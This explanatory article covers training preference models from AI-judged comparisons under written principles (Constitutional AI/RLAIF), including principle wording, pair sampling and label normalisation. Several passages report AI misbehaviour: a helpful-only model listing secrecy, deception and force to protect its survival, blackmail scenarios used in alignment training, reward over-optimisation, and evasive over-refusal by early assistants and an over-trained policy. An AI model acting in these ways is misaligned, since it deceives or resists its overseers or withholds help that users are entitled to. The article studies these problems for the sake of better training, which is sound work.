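# Training a preference model on comparisons judged by written principles, and using it as the reward in reinforcement learning

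## The procedure in outline and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model to follow written principles. One language model judges which of two responses better follows the principles, a second model learns from many such comparisons to score single responses, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model being trained so that its responses score higher. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and used it to train a harmless assistant without any human labels marking outputs as harmful. The method is adapted from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people make the comparisons and the other steps are the same.

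A prompt is the text a model receives, usually a user's message and any conversation before it, and a response is the text the model produces. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The term fits because a language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one each time it runs; training changes those probabilities.

The judge, which Bai and colleagues call the feedback model, is a language model that takes a principle and two responses and chooses between the responses. The preference model, also called a reward model, takes one prompt and one response and returns a numerical score. It gets no principle as input, so the principles can influence the reinforcement learning only through their effect on its scores.

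The constitution is the set of principles, which may be a short list or a long document. In slides for a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes it as an input to the pipeline that produces the training data, not a description of how the finished model behaves. The distinction matters when checking a training run, because a principle in the constitution can have little effect on the policy if the judge misapplied it or the preference model didn't learn the pattern in the judge's choices.

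### One request from start to finish

Bai and colleagues explain part of their method with a user who asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The same request can illustrate the whole procedure. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

The policy generates two responses to the request. Response A declines, explains that entering someone else's network without permission invades their privacy and may be illegal, and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. Response B is one sentence, "I can't help with that." A program puts the request, both responses and one principle from the constitution into a multiple-choice question for the judge. One of the 2022 principles is to choose the response "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Neither response helps with the break-in, so the judge assigns only a mildly higher probability to A (0.61) than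 to B (0.39). The request, the two responses and these probabilities, which serve as the label, make up one comparison. The procedure needs a large number of comparisons across different prompts.

The preference model then trains on the whole collection of comparisons. Afterwards it might give response A a score of 1.3 and response B a score of 0.85. Only the gap between the scores is meaningful, and a gap of 0.45 matches the judge's 61 per cent. The preference model is useful because it can also score responses that never appeared in any comparison, and reinforcement learning produces a stream of new responses that each need a score. Suppose response C names an app and explains how to use it on the neighbour's router. The judge never saw C, but C resembles responses that lost elsewhere in the data, so the preference model gives it −2.1.

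In the last step, the policy receives the wifi request again and generates a response, which the preference model scores. The learning algorithm then makes that response more probable if its score was better than the policy's usual score, and less probable if it was worse. Suppose the policy initially gave responses like A 40 per cent of the time, like B 50 per cent and like C 10 per cent. After many updates across many prompts, those shares might be 75, 24 and 1 per cent. This step does not use the judge or the constitution.

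Engineers also keep a frozen copy of the policy from the start of this step, called the reference policy, and measure how far the trained policy has moved from it. The usual measure is the KL divergence, in units called nats. It is zero when both policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses the reference policy would rarely produce. At one nat, a typical response from the trained policy is roughly 2.7 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy. The shift in the wifi example, counting only the three kinds of response, is about 0.27 nats.

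Training commonly includes a penalty for diverging from the starting policy. The preference model learned from responses much like that policy's, so its scores become less reliable as the trained policy moves further away. If the policy moves far enough, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. This is called over-optimisation, and it is the most common way for a run with a healthy-looking reward curve to fail.

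### Why Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness labels

Before 2022, people judged the comparisons. In the team's earlier RLHF, as Bai and colleagues describe it, a crowdworker saw a prompt with two responses from the model and marked the more helpful or more harmless one, depending on the task. The team collected the two kinds of data separately. For the harmlessness data, workers did red teaming, writing prompts meant to draw harmful output from the model. The team then trained a preference model on the labels and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues note that the reward in RLHF therefore already came from a model, not directly from a person, and that the 2022 work went one step further by automating the labels used to train that model.

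Part of the motive was the expense of collecting human labels. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of them, and the preference models that Bai and colleagues built for comparison used several hundred thousand. Changing the objective means collecting labels again. In *Claude's Constitution* (2023), a post for general readers, Anthropic added that labeling may expose people to disturbing text, that as responses become more numerous and complex, crowdworkers will struggle to keep up with or fully understand them, and that the time and money required shut out many researchers.

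The second complaint was that Anthropic's earlier assistant was evasive. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and once a user had said something objectionable, it could go on giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues trace this to the labels, since the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. With the wifi request, a worker who has to say which response is less harmful has no reason to mark down "I can't help with that", because it is harmless. The team wanted an assistant that still declines harmful requests but engages with the user and explains its objection.

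This second argument is a weaker case for an AI judge than it looks. The fault lay in the options the workers had to choose between, and a better instruction might have fixed it. Bai and colleagues gave a better one in 2022 when they had people compare the finished models, telling workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. They did not collect new training labels under that instruction. An AI judge makes the labels easier to correct, because a new instruction requires only editing a principle and rerunning the labelling job, rather than another round of data collection from human labellers.

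Then there was the problem of knowing what the labels added up to. Companies often keep their human labels private, but Bai and colleagues argue that publication would not help much, because nobody can read tens of thousands of individual choices and summarise the objective they jointly express. A constitution of about ten to twenty sentences can at least be read and disputed. (The team wrote sixteen principles for the comparisons, by its own account in a fairly ad hoc way.)

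How much transparency this provides is debatable, because the principles are short and general and the judge fills in the rest. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Anthropic's current constitution, said in a talk at Yale Law School, speaking for himself, that in some sense an instruction to be ethical means whatever Claude takes "ethical" to mean while generating the training data. On that view, an outsider who has read the constitution knows what the judge is asked but still has to find out how it answers. Bai and colleagues had conceded in 2022 that automated supervision could obscure decisions as well as speed them up, but they hoped that having the judge write out its reasoning would make its decisions easier to inspect.

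### The supervised stage that comes first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy already produces at least occasionally. Bai and colleagues started from an assistant whose RLHF training had covered only helpfulness, and in their example it answers the wifi request by recommending a hacking app. Two samples from such a model would probably both help with the break-in, leaving the judge no harmless response to choose. The team therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. To make the examples, they had the helpful assistant answer a request, critique the harmful parts of its answer, and then rewrite it. In the wifi example, the critique says that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal, and the revision advises against it and mentions the legal risk. The team ran four rounds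 of critique and revision on each of 182,831 red-teaming prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stayed useful. Reinforcement learning started from this fine-tuned model. A policy that already gives harmless responses fairly often has less to discover by trial and error, so the run can be shorter. The same model also wrote the response pairs for the judge, so the preference model trained on text similar to what it would later score, at least early in the run.

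The evidence is stronger for some parts of this stage than for others. The researchers found on inspection that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, while later revisions helped only sometimes. Preference models trained on human labels scored each successive revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness. The critiques mattered less than one might expect. Many were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when asked to revise without one, though small models did worse. The researchers kept this step because critiques might show some of the model's reasoning. Someone rebuilding the stage with a capable model could probably omit them, but these comparisons rely on preference model scores, which Bai and colleagues describe as less well calibrated at the high end.

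### Where people still supplied the labels

The 2022 preference model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, one for each red-teaming prompt. People had also supplied the feedback used to train the helpful assistant that wrote the critiques and revisions, and the researchers wrote by hand the worked examples that showed the judge its task. Bai and colleagues note that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both qualities. They left out human harmlessness labels to show that the technique works without them, so their choice is not evidence that this mixture is best.

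The mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data affects what the preference model's score measures. For the wifi request, the helpfulness data favour answering and the harmlessness data favour declining, and the model combines both into one number. If a trained policy turns out too compliant or too stern, the cause may be the balance between the two datasets or the wording of the principles.

### What Anthropic has published about present use

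Anthropic kept using AI comparisons after 2022, according to its public statements, but these get vaguer over time. In the 2023 post, Anthropic said that Claude's training used an updated list of principles in both stages, and that the model drew one principle for each critique and revision and one for each comparison.

A year later, Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) described a variant used in training Claude 3 for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Researchers write a list of traits. Claude generates user messages relevant to a trait, produces several responses to each message with the traits in view, and ranks the responses by how well they fit. Researchers then train a preference model on the rankings. This is largely the 2022 procedure with traits in place of harmlessness principles, but it uses no human labels. Anthropic describes writing and adjusting the traits as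 hands-on work, in which researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document of more than eighty pages that explains the reasons for its guidance and generally favours judgement over strict rules. Anthropic calls it the final authority on how Claude should behave, which is a larger role than the training input Lambert describes, but it is also a training input. According to the announcement, Claude uses the document to construct several kinds of synthetic data, including "rankings of possible responses", all of which "can be used to train" later models. Anthropic did not explain how. The rankings could train a preference model, as in 2024, or a developer could use them to select the best responses for fine-tuning, without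 a preference model.

In its summaries of individual models, Anthropic (2026) listed reinforcement from AI feedback among the techniques behind Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from February 2026. For Opus 4.6, it also listed human feedback. For the models from Claude Mythos Preview in April to Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, it mentioned only "substantial post-training" towards the values in the constitution, which may or may not have included AI comparisons.

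*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mentions "the preference model (PM) we use for RLHF", so Anthropic was still using one. The researchers wanted to teach Claude Sonnet 4 to resist temptations such as blackmail in fictional scenarios where it acts on its own. Selecting training examples with a prompted language model had only a minor effect, and selecting them by preference model score worked even less well. The researchers suspect that the preference model of the time was poorly calibrated on such situations. Most of the alignment data for the Claude 4 models had been ordinary chat.

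The newer training that Kutasov and colleagues describe adds documents about the constitution, more varied reinforcement learning environments, and responses that Claude rewrites when given the relevant part of the constitution. This rewriting closely resembles the revision step from 2022. In their experiments, the rate of misaligned behaviour was nineteen times as high without the rewriting. Anthropic has not disclosed how much of the current training uses comparisons and a preference model, and how much uses this kind of rewriting. Carlsmith said that using the constitution to create and grade training data is more important than giving it to the model as instructions, and that some of the training techniques are proprietary.

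## Writing principles that a judge can apply

The judge must be able to use a principle to choose between two responses. "Be harmless" is a poor principle for this, because the judge may find that both answers to the wifi request meet it, or that neither does. "Choose the response that is less harmful" works on almost any pair, even when both responses are bad.

### The wording of the 2022 principles

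Bai and colleagues wrote separate principles for their two stages. The ones for critique and revision are instructions to look for harm in a single response. The sixteen for the comparisons are for deciding which of two responses is better in some respect. Several mean nearly the same as "Choose the less harmful response." Others are narrower. One lists toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, one concerns illegal, unethical or immoral activity, and one favours the more "family-friendly" response. Two describe a person for the judge to imagine; one is the wise and friendly person from the wifi example, and the other is someone like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Two are mostly about manner, such as answering "in the most thoughtful, respectful and cordial manner".

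Twelve of the sixteen principles mention harm in some form, and three mention helpfulness. A program draws one principle at random for each comparison, so repeating a topic gives it more weight, and about three quarters of the labels come from a principle that mentions harm. The team probably did not choose that proportion on purpose. Anyone writing a new list should count how many principles mention each topic.

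A judge that looks only for ethical behaviour can end up preferring preachy responses. If one response to the wifi request declines politely and another refuses and calls the user a thief, a judge looking for the "more ethical and moral" response might well pick the second, because it condemns the crime more strongly. Bai and colleagues saw trained models become overly harsh with people who made harmful requests, so they rewrote some principles to steer the judge away from such responses. One principle is to compare harmfulness but "try to avoid choosing responses that are too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", and another is to prefer moral awareness "without sounding excessively condescending, reactive, annoying or condemnatory". Three of the sixteen published principles have a clause like this. Bai and colleagues had the impression that the rewording improved behaviour, but they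 published no measurement of the difference.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested wording on a larger scale. They gathered 185 principles from AI research, psychology and a public consultation, and had Llama-3-8B, a small open model, apply each one to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen between two responses. The model's choices matched the human ones 57.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best principle reached 62.5 per cent. A principle against giving financial advice reached only 51.3 per cent, probably because few of the conversations involved money. Principles that describe what a response should do had 27 per cent higher odds of matching people's choices than principles that describe what it should avoid, roughly the difference between 55 and 61 per cent. Principles about behaviour matched people's choices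 very slightly more often than principles about traits.

After training, the pattern seemed to reverse. Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned two models on comparisons judged by Anthropic's principles, then had Llama-3-8B compare their responses with those of the starting model. The trained models did best on prohibitions, winning about 63 per cent of comparisons on avoiding aggression. They did badly on positive, abstract principles such as putting humanity first, where they won about 25 per cent. The researchers suggest that models find concrete prohibitions easier to follow. But the trained models scored lowest on a negatively phrased principle about ethical sensitivity, so the subject may matter as much as the phrasing. Across all the principles, the trained models won only about 46 per cent of comparisons. Llama-3-8B is a weak judge, so neither result is a firm guide to wording principles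 for a current model.

### One principle at a time, or the whole list

Drawing one principle per comparison keeps the judge's task simple. Bai and colleagues also had the impression that it made the preference model more robust than using the same principle for every label. However, each label reflects only one consideration. The judge could instead answer once under every principle, and the developer could average the results. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) thought this might give better data but did not try it because of the computation it would require.

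Putting the whole constitution in the prompt lets the judge weigh everything relevant in a single call, but the developer cannot see how the judge weighed it. With a document like Anthropic's current constitution, a developer would have to supply either the whole text or the passages that bear on the request, because a sentence drawn at random from eighty pages of connected reasoning would often make no sense by itself.

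There is little evidence on how many principles to use. Bai and colleagues varied the number only in the supervised stage, where it did not significantly affect the harmlessness scores of the revised responses. They expected a longer list to produce more varied responses, but did not measure variety. Kyrychenko and colleagues compared all 58 principles from a later Anthropic constitution with a subset of 15. They chose the subset with a statistical method that needs no human labels, grouping principles that led to similar choices and dropping redundant ones. The model trained on 15 principles resisted more attempts to get around its safeguards (a score of 0.68 against 0.58) and refused slightly fewer harmless requests. It did about equally well on misuse, general knowledge and mathematics. A long list can evidently contain much duplication, at least for a small model.

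### Specific and general principles

Kundu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, asked whether a constitution needs to name each behaviour it is meant to prevent. Training on human labels had reduced overtly harmful output but had not stopped models from expressing a wish for power or survival. When the researchers asked a model trained only for helpfulness how it would protect something essential to its survival, it listed secrecy, deception and force.

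The researchers began with four specific principles for each of five traits: a stated desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication (three separate traits), a tendency to seek risk, and an assistant's insistence on having its own identity. A typical principle is "Which of these responses indicates less of a desire for power and control?" A language model wrote nearly 20,000 questions per trait to elicit that trait. An assistant with 6.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) produced two responses to each question. A model with 175 billion parameters then judged each pair under one of the four principles for that trait. They trained a single preference model on the judgements for all five traits.

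To test the preference model, they used about a thousand questions for each of nine related traits. Each question had a safe answer and a risky one, and they counted how often the model scored the safe answer higher. It did clearly better than preference models trained on human labels for helpfulness alone or for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It also did reasonably well on traits outside its training, such as narcissism. Larger models did better, with a sharp improvement between 52 and 175 billion parameters.

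Preference models also turned out better when they were trained on pairs of responses from the 6.4-billion-parameter assistant than on pairs from larger assistants. Kundu and colleagues suspect that the small assistant's two responses more often differed in meaning, while a large assistant's differed mainly in phrasing. If so, the judge often could not use the principle to choose between a large assistant's responses.

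The researchers then replaced the twenty specific principles with nine general ones about the good of humanity. Under one of these, the judge picks the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". In the most controlled comparison, they changed only the principles and kept the same questions and response pairs. The preference model trained with the general principles did slightly worse on average than the one trained with the specific principles, but nearly matched it on some traits. Its weakest result was on self-identity, where it scored the safe answer higher nearly 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because that trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. The general principles worked well on these traits only with the largest preference model.

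The general principles worked better than the specific ones on ordinary harm. Kundu and colleagues trained another good-for-humanity preference model on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits, and tested it on 500 pairs of responses where four crowdworkers had agreed which was more harmless. It was more accurate than the preference model trained on human harmlessness labels, even though none of its data targeted that kind of harm. The model trained on the five specific traits was less accurate than either.

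Next came reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three policies for 500 steps from the same partly trained assistant and on the same prompts, changing only the preference model:

| Comparisons behind the preference model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Good-for-humanity comparisons only | Became steadily less helpful; about as harmless as the 2022-style policy at step 250 |
| Good-for-humanity comparisons plus human helpfulness comparisons | As helpful as the 2022-style policy and nearly as harmless |
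| Harmlessness comparisons under the 2022 principles plus human helpfulness comparisons | The 2022-style policy, used as the standard |

Crowdworkers supplied the ratings in the table. On 65 questions about power, survival and the other traits, both good-for-humanity policies expressed fewer problematic desires than the 2022-style policy. The researchers scored those answers with their own trait preference model, so this result is less independent than the crowdworkers' ratings.

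An appendix on over-training shows how the policy trained without helpfulness data answered one question at different stages of training. The question was whether it would choose immortality or limitless power. It chose immortality at the start and again at step 100, when it added a remark about the dangers of power. By step 250 it declined to answer, and at step 500 it explained that it was not designed for such questions and offered to find counselling resources. Kundu and colleagues think the policy performed best around step 250 and attribute its later behaviour to the missing helpfulness data. The principles probably contributed, because under them the judge mostly looks for a lack of threat and self-interest, and a response that avoids the question has neither. This policy was the safest of the three by an automated harmfulness score, so a team relying on that score would have missed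 the problem.

Kundu and colleagues conclude that general principles can partly replace a long list of specific ones, but that specific principles still give finer control. They also describe a potentially huge problem with relying on general principles, because the model must then interpret what is good for humanity. Its interpretation comes from the training data in ways nobody can yet trace, and probably varies by language and era.

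Even specific principles leave room for interpretation, and they can contradict each other. Of the four principles on self-identity, one favours the response that shows "greater belief in the continuity of identity", while another favours a response that avoids implying an AI has a persistent identity. When a principle is drawn at random for each pair, each of the four decides about a quarter of the pairs for that trait, and some of the labels will conflict.

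### When two principles disagree

Most conflicts are less obvious. An example is the choice between response B, the one-sentence refusal of the wifi request, and a new response D. D is warm, declines to help with the break-in and suggests asking for a guest password, but adds that many people never change the default password on their router. Suppose the constitution has three principles and the judge considers them one at a time. The probabilities are illustrative.

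| Principle | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the response that gives less help with illegal activity | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Choose the friendlier and more considerate response | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Choose the response a wise person would more likely give | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A priority order can settle the conflict. If the principle on illegal activity comes first, B wins. The order also needs a rule for pairs that the top principle doesn't separate. For example, the next principle could decide when the probabilities are close to even.

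In a vote, D wins by two to one, regardless of how strongly the judge favoured either response under each principle. The outcome also depends on how the author divided the subject into principles. If the author added two paraphrases of the principle on illegal activity, B would win by three to two.

The developer can also let the judge decide by putting all three principles in one prompt. The judge could then follow the constitution and return either 0.6 for D, if it considers the hint about passwords minor, or 0.2, if it treats any hint as disqualifying.

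Drawing a principle at random doesn't settle the conflict. Over many similar pairs, a third of the labels would favour B, and the average label for D would be 0.55. The preference model would learn a slight preference for D as a by-product of mixing these labels.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the method of settling conflicts between principles matters. They argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it doesn't specify what to do when several apply. Their experiments recovered principles from human preference data, a related task. A language model read pairs of responses along with people's choices, and proposed principles that might explain those choices. A model then applied each principle to each pair and either voted for a response or marked the principle as not applicable.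 They selected thirty principles and used them to predict people's choices on new pairs, either by giving an LLM judge the whole list or by combining the votes with a fixed rule. They repeated this with six models on three datasets.

| Method of deciding | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with LLM judge, original | Agreement with LLM judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
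| LLM judge with the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority order | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |

With the original principles, switching from the judge to a majority vote changed about a quarter of the decisions. The judge was more accurate than the vote, but Clifford and colleagues suspect that it was filling gaps in the list with its own preferences. If so, its accuracy partly reflects those preferences rather than the quality of the principles.

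Different models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle applicable to a pair, they voted for the same response 72.2 per cent of the time with the original principles and 73.0 per cent with the refined ones. One model's votes on the original principles matched its votes from another run 80.5 per cent of the time. Part of the disagreement between models is therefore noise, and the rest comes from differences in interpretation.

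The researchers refined the list of principles before using it. They tested each candidate on a small sample of labelled pairs and discarded it if it rarely applied or if its votes matched the human choices less than about 55 per cent of the time. If its accuracy was between roughly 55 and 65 per cent, they had a language model rewrite it, using examples where it had succeeded and failed, and then tested it again. The original list included principles as narrow as preferring "more specific hashtags". One refined principle favours the response that keeps exactly to any numerical limits in the request, unless it contains errors or leaves out something important.

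The gains were small. The judge's accuracy rose by one percentage point, within the margin of error, and agreement between different models hardly changed. The majority vote improved most clearly, and was nearly as accurate as the judge. A developer who wants decisions that people can check may therefore give up little accuracy by counting votes, provided the principles are good enough.

These figures do not apply directly to a constitution that people write to change a model's behaviour. Clifford and colleagues were explaining choices already made, and even their best method got a third of them wrong. Also, when the judge is given one principle at a time, as in 2022, it does not have to combine principles. The disagreement between models still matters, because replacing the judge may change many labels even if the constitution stays the same.

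The "unless" clauses are worth copying because they specify how to resolve a conflict within the principle itself. For the wifi request, such a principle might read "Choose the friendlier response, unless it contains information that would help with a break-in." That favours B over D without relying on the judge's sense of proportion. An author can't foresee every such conflict. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the problem to that of a court whose rules and precedents support more than one outcome. The court chooses by considering justice or policy, then gives reasons that guide later courts. The judge model in the 2022 procedure has no record of its earlier comparisons, so its consistency depends on its general tendencies and the wording of the prompt.

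### Who writes the principles

Anthropic's researchers said in 2022 that a wider group should redo their list of principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, later tried this with members of the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), they recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything.

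Huang and colleagues chose among the rest by group-aware consensus. The software sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns, estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees with a statement, and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose one group contains 65 per cent of participants and the other 35 per cent. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74. If the larger group's support is 95 per cent and the smaller group's is 70, overall support is still about 86 per cent, but the score drops to 0.67. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would qualify. They set the cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the published Anthropic constitution they used for comparison.

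They then merged similar statements, so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight, and reworded each one as an instruction for choosing between responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described desirable behaviour.

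The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human helpfulness data. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and slightly preferred the Anthropic-constitution model for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Some individual responses differed more. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

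Huang and colleagues selected each principle independently and left the model to handle conflicts between them. They say that handling these conflicts will need much more human input. Voting can show that people want an assistant to be both objective and kind, but not which they would give up when the two conflict. They also used the same harmful prompts to generate response pairs for both models, and suggest that prompts tailored to the public principles would have been better. A principle about accessibility has little effect on the labels if few prompts lead to responses that differ in accessibility.

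## Sampling pairs and turning the judge's choice into a label

Before the judge can apply a principle, developers have to supply prompts and pairs of responses. They choose the prompts, the model that answers them and how much its answers vary.

### Prompts and the number of comparisons

Bai and colleagues used 182,831 red-teaming prompts for their harmlessness comparisons. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them. A pretrained language model, given a few examples to imitate, wrote the other 140,335, more than three quarters of the total. People wrote all the prompts for the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons.

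Generated prompts are easy to produce, but they tend to resemble the crowdworkers' examples, so kinds of harm that no crowdworker thought of will probably be rare among them. Making only one comparison per prompt at least spreads the labels over as many different requests as possible.

The reinforcement learning stage used all these prompts plus another 491,142 for red teaming and 474,300 for helpfulness, again written by a model. About three quarters of its prompts therefore had not been used in any comparison.

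### Two responses from the starting policy

Both responses in each harmlessness pair came from the supervised model that would become the starting policy for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues suspected that training the preference model on text similar to what it would later score would give better results.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, says the losing response can also come from earlier versions of the policy, a deliberately adversarial generator or human writers, and that this choice determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If every losing response to the wifi request came from a model that recommends hacking apps, the preference model could get every comparison right by penalising the names of apps, without learning whether a helpful refusal is better than a curt one.

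The two responses also have to differ, and how much they differ depends mainly on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model samples each token (a word or piece of a word) with the probability it assigns to that token. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one, so two responses to the same prompt are identical. Temperatures above 1 add variety, but also more mistakes and odd phrasing. Bai and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.

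In the earlier illustration, 40 per cent of responses to the wifi request are like A (the refusal that explains itself), 50 per cent are like B (the one-sentence refusal) and 10 per cent are like C (the hacking app). At a temperature of 1, two samples are of the same kind 42 per cent of the time, and 19 per cent of pairs contain at least one response like C. If temperature acted on whole responses instead of single tokens, lowering it to 0.5 would raise the share of same-kind pairs to 50 per cent and cut the share containing C to about 5 per cent. The judge would then have few chances to mark down responses like C, which are the most important to discourage.

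The preference model learns little from pairs of nearly identical responses. If one response is "I can't help with that" and the other is "Sorry, I can't help with that", a good judge returns a label close to 0.5. The preference model already gives the two nearly the same score, so training on that label barely changes it. Requiring the judge to pick a winner makes this worse, because the preference model then trains on a nearly random label. This may be why pairs from a small assistant worked better for Kundu and colleagues.

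### Which pairs are worth labelling

A developer can generate more than two responses to each prompt and choose which two to send to the judge. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of choosing. For each prompt in a widely used public dataset, the researchers collected responses from thirty open models. A judge then scored the two chosen responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the one with the higher average was labeled as preferred. The researchers trained a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on the dataset produced by each way of choosing and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. The model scored 0.290 before training, and the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

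| How they chose the pair | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| Largest gap in quality that a provisional reward model considered plausible | 0.629 |
| Best and worst of the thirty, after judging all of them | 0.608 |
| Pair about which the provisional model was most uncertain | 0.587 |
| At random | 0.568 |
| Two responses that both looked strong | 0.514 |
| Always the same small model against the same large one | 0.390 |

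Pairs with a clear difference in quality produced the best reward model, and pairs of two good responses did worse than random pairs. But pairing a small model with a much larger one, which nearly guarantees a large gap in quality, produced by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since every comparison involved the same two models. Random pairs did well for reward modelling, which suggests to them that variety matters more than the size of the gap.

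These results may not fully carry over to pairs from a single policy, because responses from thirty different models vary much more in quality than two samples from one. A preference model trained only on obvious differences might also be poor at judging subtle ones. *ToolRM* (2025), which describes a reward model for AI systems that use software tools, instead balances the training set across weak and strong preferences.

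Selecting pairs carefully seems to gain little when the responses all come from the current policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs selected using the policy's uncertainty. The policies were trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses comparisons without a separate preference model. The selected pairs gave no consistent advantage, and each round of selecting, labelling and updating took about twenty times as long. Selection did help one small model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. The paper tested only one selection method, on policies with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

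For the 2022 procedure, this evidence favours a simple method in which a team samples several responses per prompt from the starting policy, discards near-duplicates and chooses pairs at random from the rest. If too few of these pairs show a clear difference, the team can look for prompts that draw more varied responses from the policy, or vary the instructions given to it. Melikidze and colleagues varied the instructions, telling each model to be particularly helpful, truthful or honest, with the quality chosen at random.

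### Reading the judge's answer as a probability

A program then writes the judge's prompt for each pair. In the 2022 version, the prompt presents the conversation, then the principle phrased as a question, then the two responses as options (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:". Several worked examples in the same format come first, each with its own randomly drawn principle. The judge was normally a pretrained model with no assistant training. Such a model continues whatever text it is given, and the examples make an option letter the natural continuation.

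The program reads the probability that the judge assigns to each option as the next piece of text, so the judge does not need to write anything. Software usually reports this as a log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which is zero for a certainty and increasingly negative for less likely text. Suppose the judge gives log-probabilities of −0.4 to response A and −1.6 to response B for the wifi request, which correspond to probabilities of 0.67 and 0.20. The remaining 0.13 is the probability of continuations that are not answers, such as a line break.

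Normalisation removes that remainder by dividing each option's probability by the total for both. Writing *a* and *b* for the two log-probabilities:

P(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.20) = 0.77

A judge can often express the same verdict with several tokens, such as a letter with or without a space before it. The formula in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict before normalising. The paper calls a single sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of this probability, because it records which side won but not by how much.

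Normalising can hide the fact that a judge was unlikely to answer with either option. If the log-probabilities of A and B were −6 and −7, the formula would give A 0.73, even though the judge had assigned less than half a per cent to the two options together. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often something like this happens with five small open models, each told to answer with exactly one character. Two nearly always did, but on one set of technical questions the other three, all from the Qwen3 family, would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12 to 49 per cent of pairs.

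When the researchers took the more probable of the two verdict tokens for those pairs anyway, the choice depended on the order of the responses 90 per cent of the time, and almost always favoured the one shown first. When they instead let the judge write until it reached a conclusion, its verdict depended on the order 47.5 per cent of the time. The judge's overall accuracy hardly changed, because its accuracy on these pairs was close to chance with both methods.

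The remedy is to log the total probability on the two options, or how often the judge's most likely first token is a verdict. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting the second figure, which requires no human labels. They found that it varies with small details. For one judge, replacing the option labels X and Y with 1 and 2 raised it from 51 to 68 per cent. A rate measured with someone else's judge or prompt therefore cannot be relied on.

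### Asking again with the order reversed

The 0.77 for response A reflects both its content and its position. To separate them, the program asks the judge again with response B first. Suppose the judge now gives −0.9 to response A and −0.7 to response B. All the values are illustrative.

| Order | Log-probability of A | Log-probability of B | Normalised probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | −0.4 | −1.6 | 0.77 |
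| B first | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.45 |
| Average | | | 0.61 |

The average, 0.61, is the soft label. Either pass alone would have given a poor label, since the first makes the preference for A look strong and the second reverses it. In this example, position affected the judge more than the principle did, because being first raises a response's log-probability relative to the other's by 0.7, while A's better content raises it by only 0.5.

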